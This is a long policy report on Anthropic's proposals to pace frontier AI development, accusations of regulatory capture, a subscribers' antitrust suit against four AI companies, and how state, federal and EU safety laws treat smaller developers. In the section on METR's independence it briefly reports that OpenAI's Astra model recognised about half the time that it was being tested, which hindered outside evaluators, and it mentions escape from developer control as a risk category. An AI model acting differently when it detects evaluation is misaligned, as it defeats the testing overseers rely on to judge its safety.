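| OpenAI's November essay | Limits on superintelligence that the labs agree on | Publication of its perplexity figures | No agreement |

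### Is pacing a substitute for a pause?

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not. David T's theory would predict this position.

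Events in early September also make pacing look like a response to a stronger demand. Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, Coxon resigned on the 8th, and Amodei's essay came out on the 12th. But the staff letter had already used the language of pacing in July. After the November essay, Casar wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Amodei was also asking for a law, though a much less restrictive one than Casar's.

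Whether pacing can replace a pause depends mostly on how much time it would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates this using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, which favours a pause. The estimates are medians, and Lifland stresses that those for the 60-to-90-day wait are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
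|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every incremental improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| A wait of 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer.

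In September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, the waiting period would supply only a small part of that, and most would have to come from the fifth principle. That principle also makes pacing hard to distinguish from a pause, because an agency that refused to let a company train a more capable model until its safeguards improved would be imposing a pause on that company, with conditions for ending it. The agency could use this power often or never, depending on how strict it was.

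Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. This would work even if nobody could judge whether a model was safe, and it would directly constrain Anthropic's plan to have each model help build the next. Amodei preferred to let an agency block particular models, which leaves more room to dispute the evidence in each case, much of which the companies would supply. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its real policy, and worries that a less scrupulous developer could easily satisfy a reporting rule on paper.

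It is also unclear how firmly Amodei rejects a pause in principle. His first reason applies to a pause that China does not join, and in September he had placed a full pause at the top of his ladder of cooperation with China. thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. His answer would help show whether his objection rests on a judgement about China or a wish to keep building.

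### Could the leaders slow down by themselves?

In September David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, responded to the essay by arguing that if the leaders of the top AI companies believed what they said, they could slow down without anyone's permission or a new law. Vance's "Trojan horse" remark rests on a similar suspicion that calls for regulation have a hidden purpose. In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs could absorb its fixed costs but developers of small custom models could not.

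Both leading companies have since slowed a little without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic postponed its next training run. Sacks was right that they did not need permission for this. But these pauses lasted weeks, and the companies' reply is about longer delays.

Rodriguez sets out that reply in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Each week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. So even if every company thinks a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to go first. Anthropic adds that a pause by one lab would not make the world safer either. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes at second hand the company's view that such a pause "would change who the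 front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

The commercial half of this argument is well supported. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, and Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI said in its safety framework in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

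The New Indian Express describes a model of such races by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players compete, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one of the four possible outcomes, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. A binding rule with reliable checks would help both of them in that case, and a sincere company would ask for one. In another outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The newspaper's writer thinks that Amodei's essay assumes this second outcome and that export controls would not end it. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it runs short of chips.

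The safety half of the argument is weaker. It assumes that the company slowing down is more careful than the one that would overtake it, which every company can believe of itself. It also fits badly with Amodei's account of why Anthropic exists. He says that competitors often copy Anthropic's responsible practices, and that a company can have some of this influence even when it isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic would keep some influence after losing first place. The embedded evaluators are a recent example of such copying, since Altman matched the commitment within hours. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay, and no company has copied Anthropic's six weeks, so competitors may only copy practices that require little sacrifice.

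If so, the leaders cannot slow development much by acting alone, and their request for a common rule makes sense whether they are sincere or only want relief from competition. Il Foglio argues that a company's self-imposed constraint becomes an advantage only if the state extends it to rivals. That is true of any rule a company already follows, including one that everybody needs. Embedded evaluators would raise rivals' costs in Salop and Scheffman's sense only if they burdened Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Altman's quick acceptance suggests that Anthropic's closest rival did not expect that.

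### Self-policing and the share sale

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought he should not set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them once they got in its way. Amodei had pointed to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf replied that these supervisors have influence only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expected oversight more like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron.

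Part of this objection was too strong even in September, because Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. It became weaker in November, when he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf's point does apply to current arrangements, and more strongly to OpenAI's November plan, in which the labs would set limits for one another. Karpf also endorsed a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively. Neither company's essay offers this alternative.

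Karpf also objected to the timing. Amodei published the September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Karpf remarked that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the essay was a marketing ploy for the sale, but takes Amodei at his word. Warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet does advertise it.

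The order of events does not fit the marketing theory very well. Amodei had been warning the Senate about catastrophic risks since 2023, and he made his strictest demands on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, when Anthropic already had the money. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors do not seem to have expected the proposals to do the company much harm, perhaps because they thought Congress would never pass them. Mynavi News reports that investors also noticed a more encouraging detail in the essay, that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had been buying from other companies.

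Going public may matter more for its effect on Anthropic's future decisions than as evidence of the company's motives in September. Its shareholders invested for growth, and they will have a say in those decisions if a voluntary delay becomes expensive.

### Is METR independent?

Amodei named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, as an example of an evaluator. METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident, and in October Anthropic agreed to let it assess the company's models and safety practices. If the law required evaluators and those evaluators were close to Anthropic, the company would gain a friendly inspector, and its competitors would have to let the same inspector into their offices.

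In its criticism of METR, The American Conservative alleges a personal connection to Anthropic. It reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Holden Karnofsky helped to found. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. The magazine acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Both statements can be true, because a grant from Open Philanthropy is not a payment from Anthropic. The connection would matter much more if Karnofsky still had a say in grants to METR. It does show how few people work in this field, and how hard it would be to find evaluators with no ties to anyone they evaluate.

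An evaluator has a clearer conflict of interest when the company under review pays it. According to the same magazine, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with that much income at stake has a reason to stay on good terms with its client, as Arthur Andersen did.

Even if the money came from elsewhere, Karpf argues, an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Matching the companies' engineering salaries would reduce the temptation, but someone would have to fund the higher pay.

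Evaluators also lack power. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. thezvi adds that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

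METR has published at least one finding that was awkward for Amodei's argument. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, on well-specified tasks, and that much of the increase came from AI itself. A company calling for a slowdown would not choose to publicise this, though it might not mind if it were also selling shares. One report cannot prove that METR is independent, but it makes it hard to argue that METR simply repeats Anthropic's views.

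A law could solve some of these problems. Under Amodei's third principle, evaluators could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses, and the company could no longer dismiss them at will. The risk of capture would then shift to the licensing process. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* spoke of METR's "monopoly on trust". If the government licensed only one or two organisations, their ties to the companies would matter much more than they do now.

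### What has become law

The frontier developer laws that Anthropic supported are state transparency laws. Amodei says the company helped to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. Congress has not enacted the mandatory tests, the power to block models, the waiting period or compulsory evaluators, nor has it enacted the Sanders and Casar ban.

Cooperation with China has advanced slightly. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this is far less than an agreed limit on development. The evaluators at Anthropic, its 14-day wait and the evaluators OpenAI promised are all voluntary measures, and no federal law would stop either company from dropping them.

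## Would an agreed slowdown be an illegal cartel?

If competing AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, they might break American antitrust law even if their aim was safety. Critics call such an agreement a cartel, a private deal in which competitors limit competition. Regulatory capture works through government instead. American law prohibits most cartels but permits most lobbying, so companies can lawfully ask the government for a slowdown that they could not arrange themselves without legal risk.

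Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning the court will not consider any justification. These include price-fixing and agreements to restrict output.

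Oil producers who agree to pump less can charge more for each barrel. AI companies that agreed to delay better models would leave customers with a worse product than competition would have given them, and would save some of the money they now spend keeping up with each other. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat this as a restriction of output. It thinks a court would take a very different view if the companies jointly funded safety research but each set its own timetable.

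### Why companies may lobby together

The right to lobby jointly comes from a fight between railroads and truckers, like the one behind Stigler's figures on weight limits. After the Second World War, a group of eastern railroads paid for a publicity campaign against long-distance trucking and disguised part of it as spontaneous public opinion. Pennsylvania's governor then vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads, according to Middle Tennessee State University's legal encyclopedia. In *Eastern R. Conf. v. Noerr Motors*, 41 truck operators and their trade association accused 24 railroads and a public relations firm of conspiring to monopolise the freight business.

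In 1961, the US Supreme Court unanimously sided with the railroads, holding that the Sherman Act does not stop people from joining together to seek a law, even one that would restrain trade or create a monopoly. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after the railroad case and another from 1965. The Court limited the doctrine in 1972, when it decided that the right to petition does not necessarily protect companies that act together to keep others from using courts and agencies (MTSU).

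Even if David T's accusation were entirely true, the lobbying it describes would generally be legal. The Sherman Act would probably not stop an AI company from campaigning for licences purely to ruin its smaller competitors. The Act does apply to agreements between the companies.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They claim this harms subscribers because slower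 progress would make a subscription worth less.

The plaintiffs also argue that the coordination began months earlier, and cite the July staff letter on pacing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* says the labs signed the letter, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) correctly attributes it to their staff. The letter is weaker evidence as a result, because employees' signatures do not commit their employers, although OpenAI and Anthropic did endorse it. It was also addressed to the government, so the companies can argue that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects it.

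The plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and say they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as the complaint puts it (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The case therefore does not challenge conduct that the law protects, or most of what critics mean by regulatory capture.

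There is little public evidence of an agreement. Altman agreed with Amodei but promised only embedded evaluators, which do not delay a model. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but showing that competitors expressed the same view or behaved alike is not usually enough. The companies' later conduct was not very similar either, since OpenAI's pause came about two months before Anthropic's postponement.

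Private talks between the companies could matter more. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three had also been sharing information since at least April to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Talks about attacks on their models would probably be lawful, but talks about when each company planned to release its next model could amount to the agreement that the plaintiffs need to prove.

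The allegations remain unproven, and the reported disputes so far have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and send them to arbitration, where a private decision-maker would rule instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

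Another claim of this kind failed early. ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send their claims to arbitration but threw out the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, writing that the government need not take part in talks between the labs but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting safety work. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver to hold safety talks with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI would have gained as much as Anthropic from permission to stop competing, so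 its lack of interest in a waiver is some evidence against a joint plan to obtain that permission.

In October Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. An exemption that covered only conversations about dangerous capabilities would do customers little harm, but one that covered limits on development would permit what the plaintiffs say is illegal, and it would be a favour from the government. Companies could lawfully lobby for the right to form a cartel, and the accusation that they are forming one would then be part of the accusation that they use safety arguments to win favourable regulation.

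The American Conservative finds a precedent in the Great Depression, when General Electric president Gerard Swope promoted government-backed trade associations to keep prices high. His plan helped inspire the National Recovery Administration, and the magazine says companies formed cartels under it.

Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson made the strongest argument against a waiver. He said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing with each other. This is a good reason not to grant broad versions of both, though it does not show why Amodei asked.

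Other objections came from both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, broadly agreed and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

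In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published unsigned answers from antitrust experts on whether companies that coordinate for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate the companies in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one was open to an exemption.

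The experts' preference for guidance suggests that Amodei's legal worry was reasonable, even if his remedy was too generous. In its final weeks, the Biden administration withdrew the agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing them, as CEI, a free-market think tank, complained. Felstead had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that the risk of antitrust scrutiny might deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

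New guidance would show companies what the federal agencies were likely to challenge, and a court might find it persuasive, but it would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Companies that lose a private antitrust case have to pay three times the damage they caused. The subscribers sued within a week of the essay, so the legal risk was real regardless of why Amodei raised it.

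### Can safety justify an agreement?

The closest precedent is unfavourable to the companies. In *National Soc. of Professional Engineers v. U. S.*, a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics, which barred members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public.

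The U.S. Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It accepted that engineers often work on projects that affect public safety, but held that this did not justify an exception. MTSU's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* adds that the First Amendment did not protect the engineers' agreement. The engineers lost because they had restrained competition themselves, unlike the railroads, which won because they had asked a government to act.

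An AI company could argue that its case differs from the engineers' because a failed bridge mostly harms the people near it, while Amodei and others fear a catastrophe that would reach people who never bought an AI product. Felstead thinks a court might therefore view a pause more favourably if outsiders monitored it and only a failed safety test could trigger it. Such a pause would also be narrower than the engineers' rule, which covered safe and dangerous projects alike. But the Court rejected the whole idea that competition might be too dangerous for an industry, and narrowing the agreement does not overcome that objection. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that agencies had either the authority or the expertise to weigh safety against competition.

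The legal risk depends heavily on how the companies arrange a slowdown.

| Arrangement | Likely position under federal antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by itself | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Companies jointly ask for a law | Generally lawful under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine |
| Companies share technical warnings about attacks | Little risk if they leave out prices, output and business plans |
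| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test can hold back another's product |
| Companies sign an agreement to pause | Serious risk that a court finds it illegal per se |
| A statute makes every developer pause | Little risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a private pause work would also make it easier to challenge in court. Each company would want a firm commitment from the others, a way to check it and a penalty for breaking it. Felstead points out that these terms would prove an agreement existed. The American Conservative argues that the same features are signs of a cartel. It compares Amodei's wish to verify safety commitments with the railroads' support for published rates, which kept any railroad from secretly undercutting the others.

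So a company that sincerely wanted an industry-wide slowdown and followed legal advice would ask for a statute. This gives Anthropic an innocent reason for the lobbying that Sacks and Vance find suspicious. But antitrust law makes lobbying the safest course for a company that wants to hurt its competitors too, so we can infer little about a company's motive from its choice to lobby rather than make a private deal.

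### What the case could reveal about motive

The court can rule without deciding why the companies wanted to slow down. A sincere fear of catastrophe would probably not excuse an agreement to restrict output, and a selfish motive would not normally make the companies liable if they only lobbied. A verdict for the subscribers would therefore establish that the companies made an unlawful agreement, but not that they used safety as a pretext.

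The internal documents could be much more informative than the verdict. If the companies fail to end the case early, the plaintiffs can demand emails and planning papers and question executives under oath. Messages from before 12 September could show whether the companies had arranged their public replies to Amodei. Financial forecasts could show whether Anthropic expected pacing to cost it money or to save it from an expensive race. An email in which an executive welcomed the waiver as a chance to cut research spending would be direct evidence of purpose, which the public record lacks. A plan to accept a costly delay even if competitors gained would be evidence of sincerity. Many executives probably had both motives, and the documents may show both.

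The public might see little of this. Companies can ask the court to keep commercial secrets confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone testifies. In a separate antitrust dispute, a Texas judge ordered Musk's companies and Apple to hand over their settlement for him to read in private, after OpenAI demanded to see it (Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). Accepting lobbying may also limit what the subscribers can obtain. The documents most informative about capture would be those in which the companies planned their approach to Congress, and the companies can argue that these are irrelevant to the case.

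## Do the proposed safety rules shut out smaller rivals and open models?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do little to keep small developers out of the market, because most of their duties and all of their fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument that safety rules shut out competitors is stronger for Europe's AI Act and some of the 2026 federal proposals. It is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers could not comply with certain rules no matter how much money they had.

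### Where the laws draw the line

Most of these rules start from the computing power that goes into training a model, counted in arithmetic operations. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A rough calculation shows what that costs. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that capacity:

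10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the training run would cost about $140 million. The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties once training reaches 10^25 operations, which would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments.

Few models exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 operations. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed three that did (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the think tank CSIS, used Epoch's estimates to conclude that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, and Anthropic, which has no model among the three, has written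 a safety framework to comply with SB 53.

| Rule | Where the heaviest duties begin | Main duties at that level | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents, keep it secure | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% |
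| SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as SB 53 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a duty to register | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10^26 operations, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body, yearly audits | $1 million a day for breaking the disclosure rules |
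| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | 10^25 operations, with $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Outside evaluation, a risk report every six months | Fines that grow with worldwide revenue |

### What the disclosure laws ask of a small developer

*California Senate Bill 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets two levels of requirements. At the lower level, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but earns $500 million or less must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. The company must also report serious safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law sets no fine for a company of this size that breaks these rules.

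Larger developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the dangers from using their own models internally. These rules mostly require developers to document work that the leading companies already do.

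SB 53 normally doesn't cover a start-up that adapts another developer's model, because it applies only to a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, the threshold amount of computing power. New York's law similarly exempts companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

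New York does add some burdens. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must register with the state's financial regulator and help fund a new oversight office. That office can write further rules, so the duties could grow. Davis Wright Tremaine says California did not give its own agency this power. The Act exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research, but not universities elsewhere.

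Both states softened their laws before finishing them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the September text, lists changes lawmakers made in response to opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the outside audits planned for 2030. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, a change Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 a year earlier. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

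Raising the revenue threshold helped smaller developers, but cutting the fines helped only large ones, because only they can be fined. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just crossed the threshold, and less than 0.002% for Anthropic, whose sales are running at about $68 billion a year. If these laws show regulatory capture at all, it took the form of weak rules.

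New York's final RAISE Act dropped a provision covering cheap models made by distillation, which is particularly hard to explain as an attempt to keep out rivals. The provision, in an earlier version of the bill, applied if the computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks lawmakers added it because of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had reportedly cost only $6 million. An established company worried about cheap competitors would have wanted to keep the provision.

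Lighter rules for small companies weaken safety. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell would stay in California's lighter tier, however dangerous its model. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law. The computing power used in training is also becoming a worse guide to a model's danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would rather regulate large developers as companies than model by model, as American law does with banks and insurers.

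### SB 1047 and the European rules

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* had no revenue test. It covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. According to National Law Review, it also covered some adapted models, if the adaptation used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. A company that spends $100 million on one training run is not small in the ordinary sense, but it might be a start-up with no sales.

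Such a start-up would have needed a safety protocol, a shutdown mechanism and cybersecurity protections in place before it began training, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The fines were also larger. The law firm Pillsbury gives the maximum as 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. The maximum first fine was therefore $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, and $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power. A fine that rises with training cost does not favour the biggest developers in the way a flat fine does.

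Europe's AI Act covers smaller models. Its basic duties, technical documentation and a copyright policy, start at 10^23 operations, or about $140,000 of computing by the calculation above. At 10^25 operations, a developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whatever the developer's revenue. The AI Office can extend these extra duties to a smaller model if it considers the model dangerous enough.

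The fixed threshold has come to cover more developers as training runs have grown. Corporate Europe Observatory thought in 2023 that only GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 operations, but by May 2026 Epoch's list had about eighteen models above that level. The maximum fine can also be a larger share of revenue for small companies. A developer with €50 million in sales could in theory owe €15 million, or 30% of its revenue, while a large one could owe no more than 3%.

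Of the laws now in force, the AI Act is therefore the strongest evidence for the barrier-to-entry argument. Yet the big American companies spent 2022 and 2023 trying to weaken it. The voluntary code of practice that spells out the duties also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe. This helps developers behind the frontier, because similarity is much easier to show for their models than for the most capable one on the market.

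### The federal proposals

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July. It has three levels, measured over the previous three years:

- **Any frontier developer** must publish a report with each new model and report incidents within 72 hours.
- **A large developer**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
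- **A very large developer**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also retain a licensed body to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The bill lets the officials who run the scheme raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The rules at the lowest level are still tougher than those in California or New York. Frontier developers of any size can be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a start-up that published its report a month late could be fined up to about $30 million. Lawmakers could fix this by copying the state laws, which reserve fines for large developers.

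Critics worry more about the assessors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter essay by amuse on X, compares them to bridge inspectors. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The essay acknowledges that only very large developers would need a licensed assessor, so the shortage would delay the market leaders first. But large developers below that size would need yearly auditors, whose staff would also need experience of frontier safety. Few people have that experience, and the market leaders could outbid everyone else for them.

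Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released with Amodei's June essay, is broader than the state laws in one respect, because it sets the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of theirs. But it exempts any developer that neither earns $500 million a year from AI nor spends $1 billion a year on AI research. A laboratory that spends that much on research but has no customers would therefore be covered, although it would escape in California. The framework also suggests paying evaluators from government money or a common industry fund, which could make evaluation cheaper for smaller developers, depending on who paid into the fund.

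Erick Erickson argued in a Townhall column that start-ups cannot absorb the fixed costs of audits, and that if approval depended on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". But under these proposals, a company below the threshold needs no approval, so staying below it is an advantage. Erickson's argument works better for a company trying to catch up with Anthropic, because that company would have to cross the threshold.

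Erickson also complained that Amodei's September essay ignored product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would cost Anthropic more than audits would. But the June framework had already said that complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits, and Amodei repeated this in his November essay.

### Disclosure and licensing

A disclosure law lets a developer release a model once it has published the required documents, while a licensing law requires someone else's approval first. The wait and the risk of refusal matter much more to a start-up with one product than to a company that can keep selling older models. Several proposals fall between the two, and their effect depends largely on whether a developer can release its model if the government does nothing.

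The draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in the autumn would let a model stay on the market unless a court blocked it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a high bar for blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. This is closer to a product recall than to a licence, and it would not keep many newcomers out.

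The draft might not stop many dangerous models either. Baker Botts notes that, judging by the incidents the leading companies have disclosed, AI has not yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Overriding them fits the June framework only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strictest proposals, and it conflicts somewhat with Amodei's later wish for a federal law that mainly set a minimum standard. The parts of the draft that deserve suspicion are therefore mostly those that limit the government.

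Amodei's five November principles would give the government more power. A company behind the leaders might cope with the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days more easily than they would, since it can learn from models that others have already released. But if an agency with power over training required every company to do the same safety work first, a newcomer would have to pay for all of it before earning anything.

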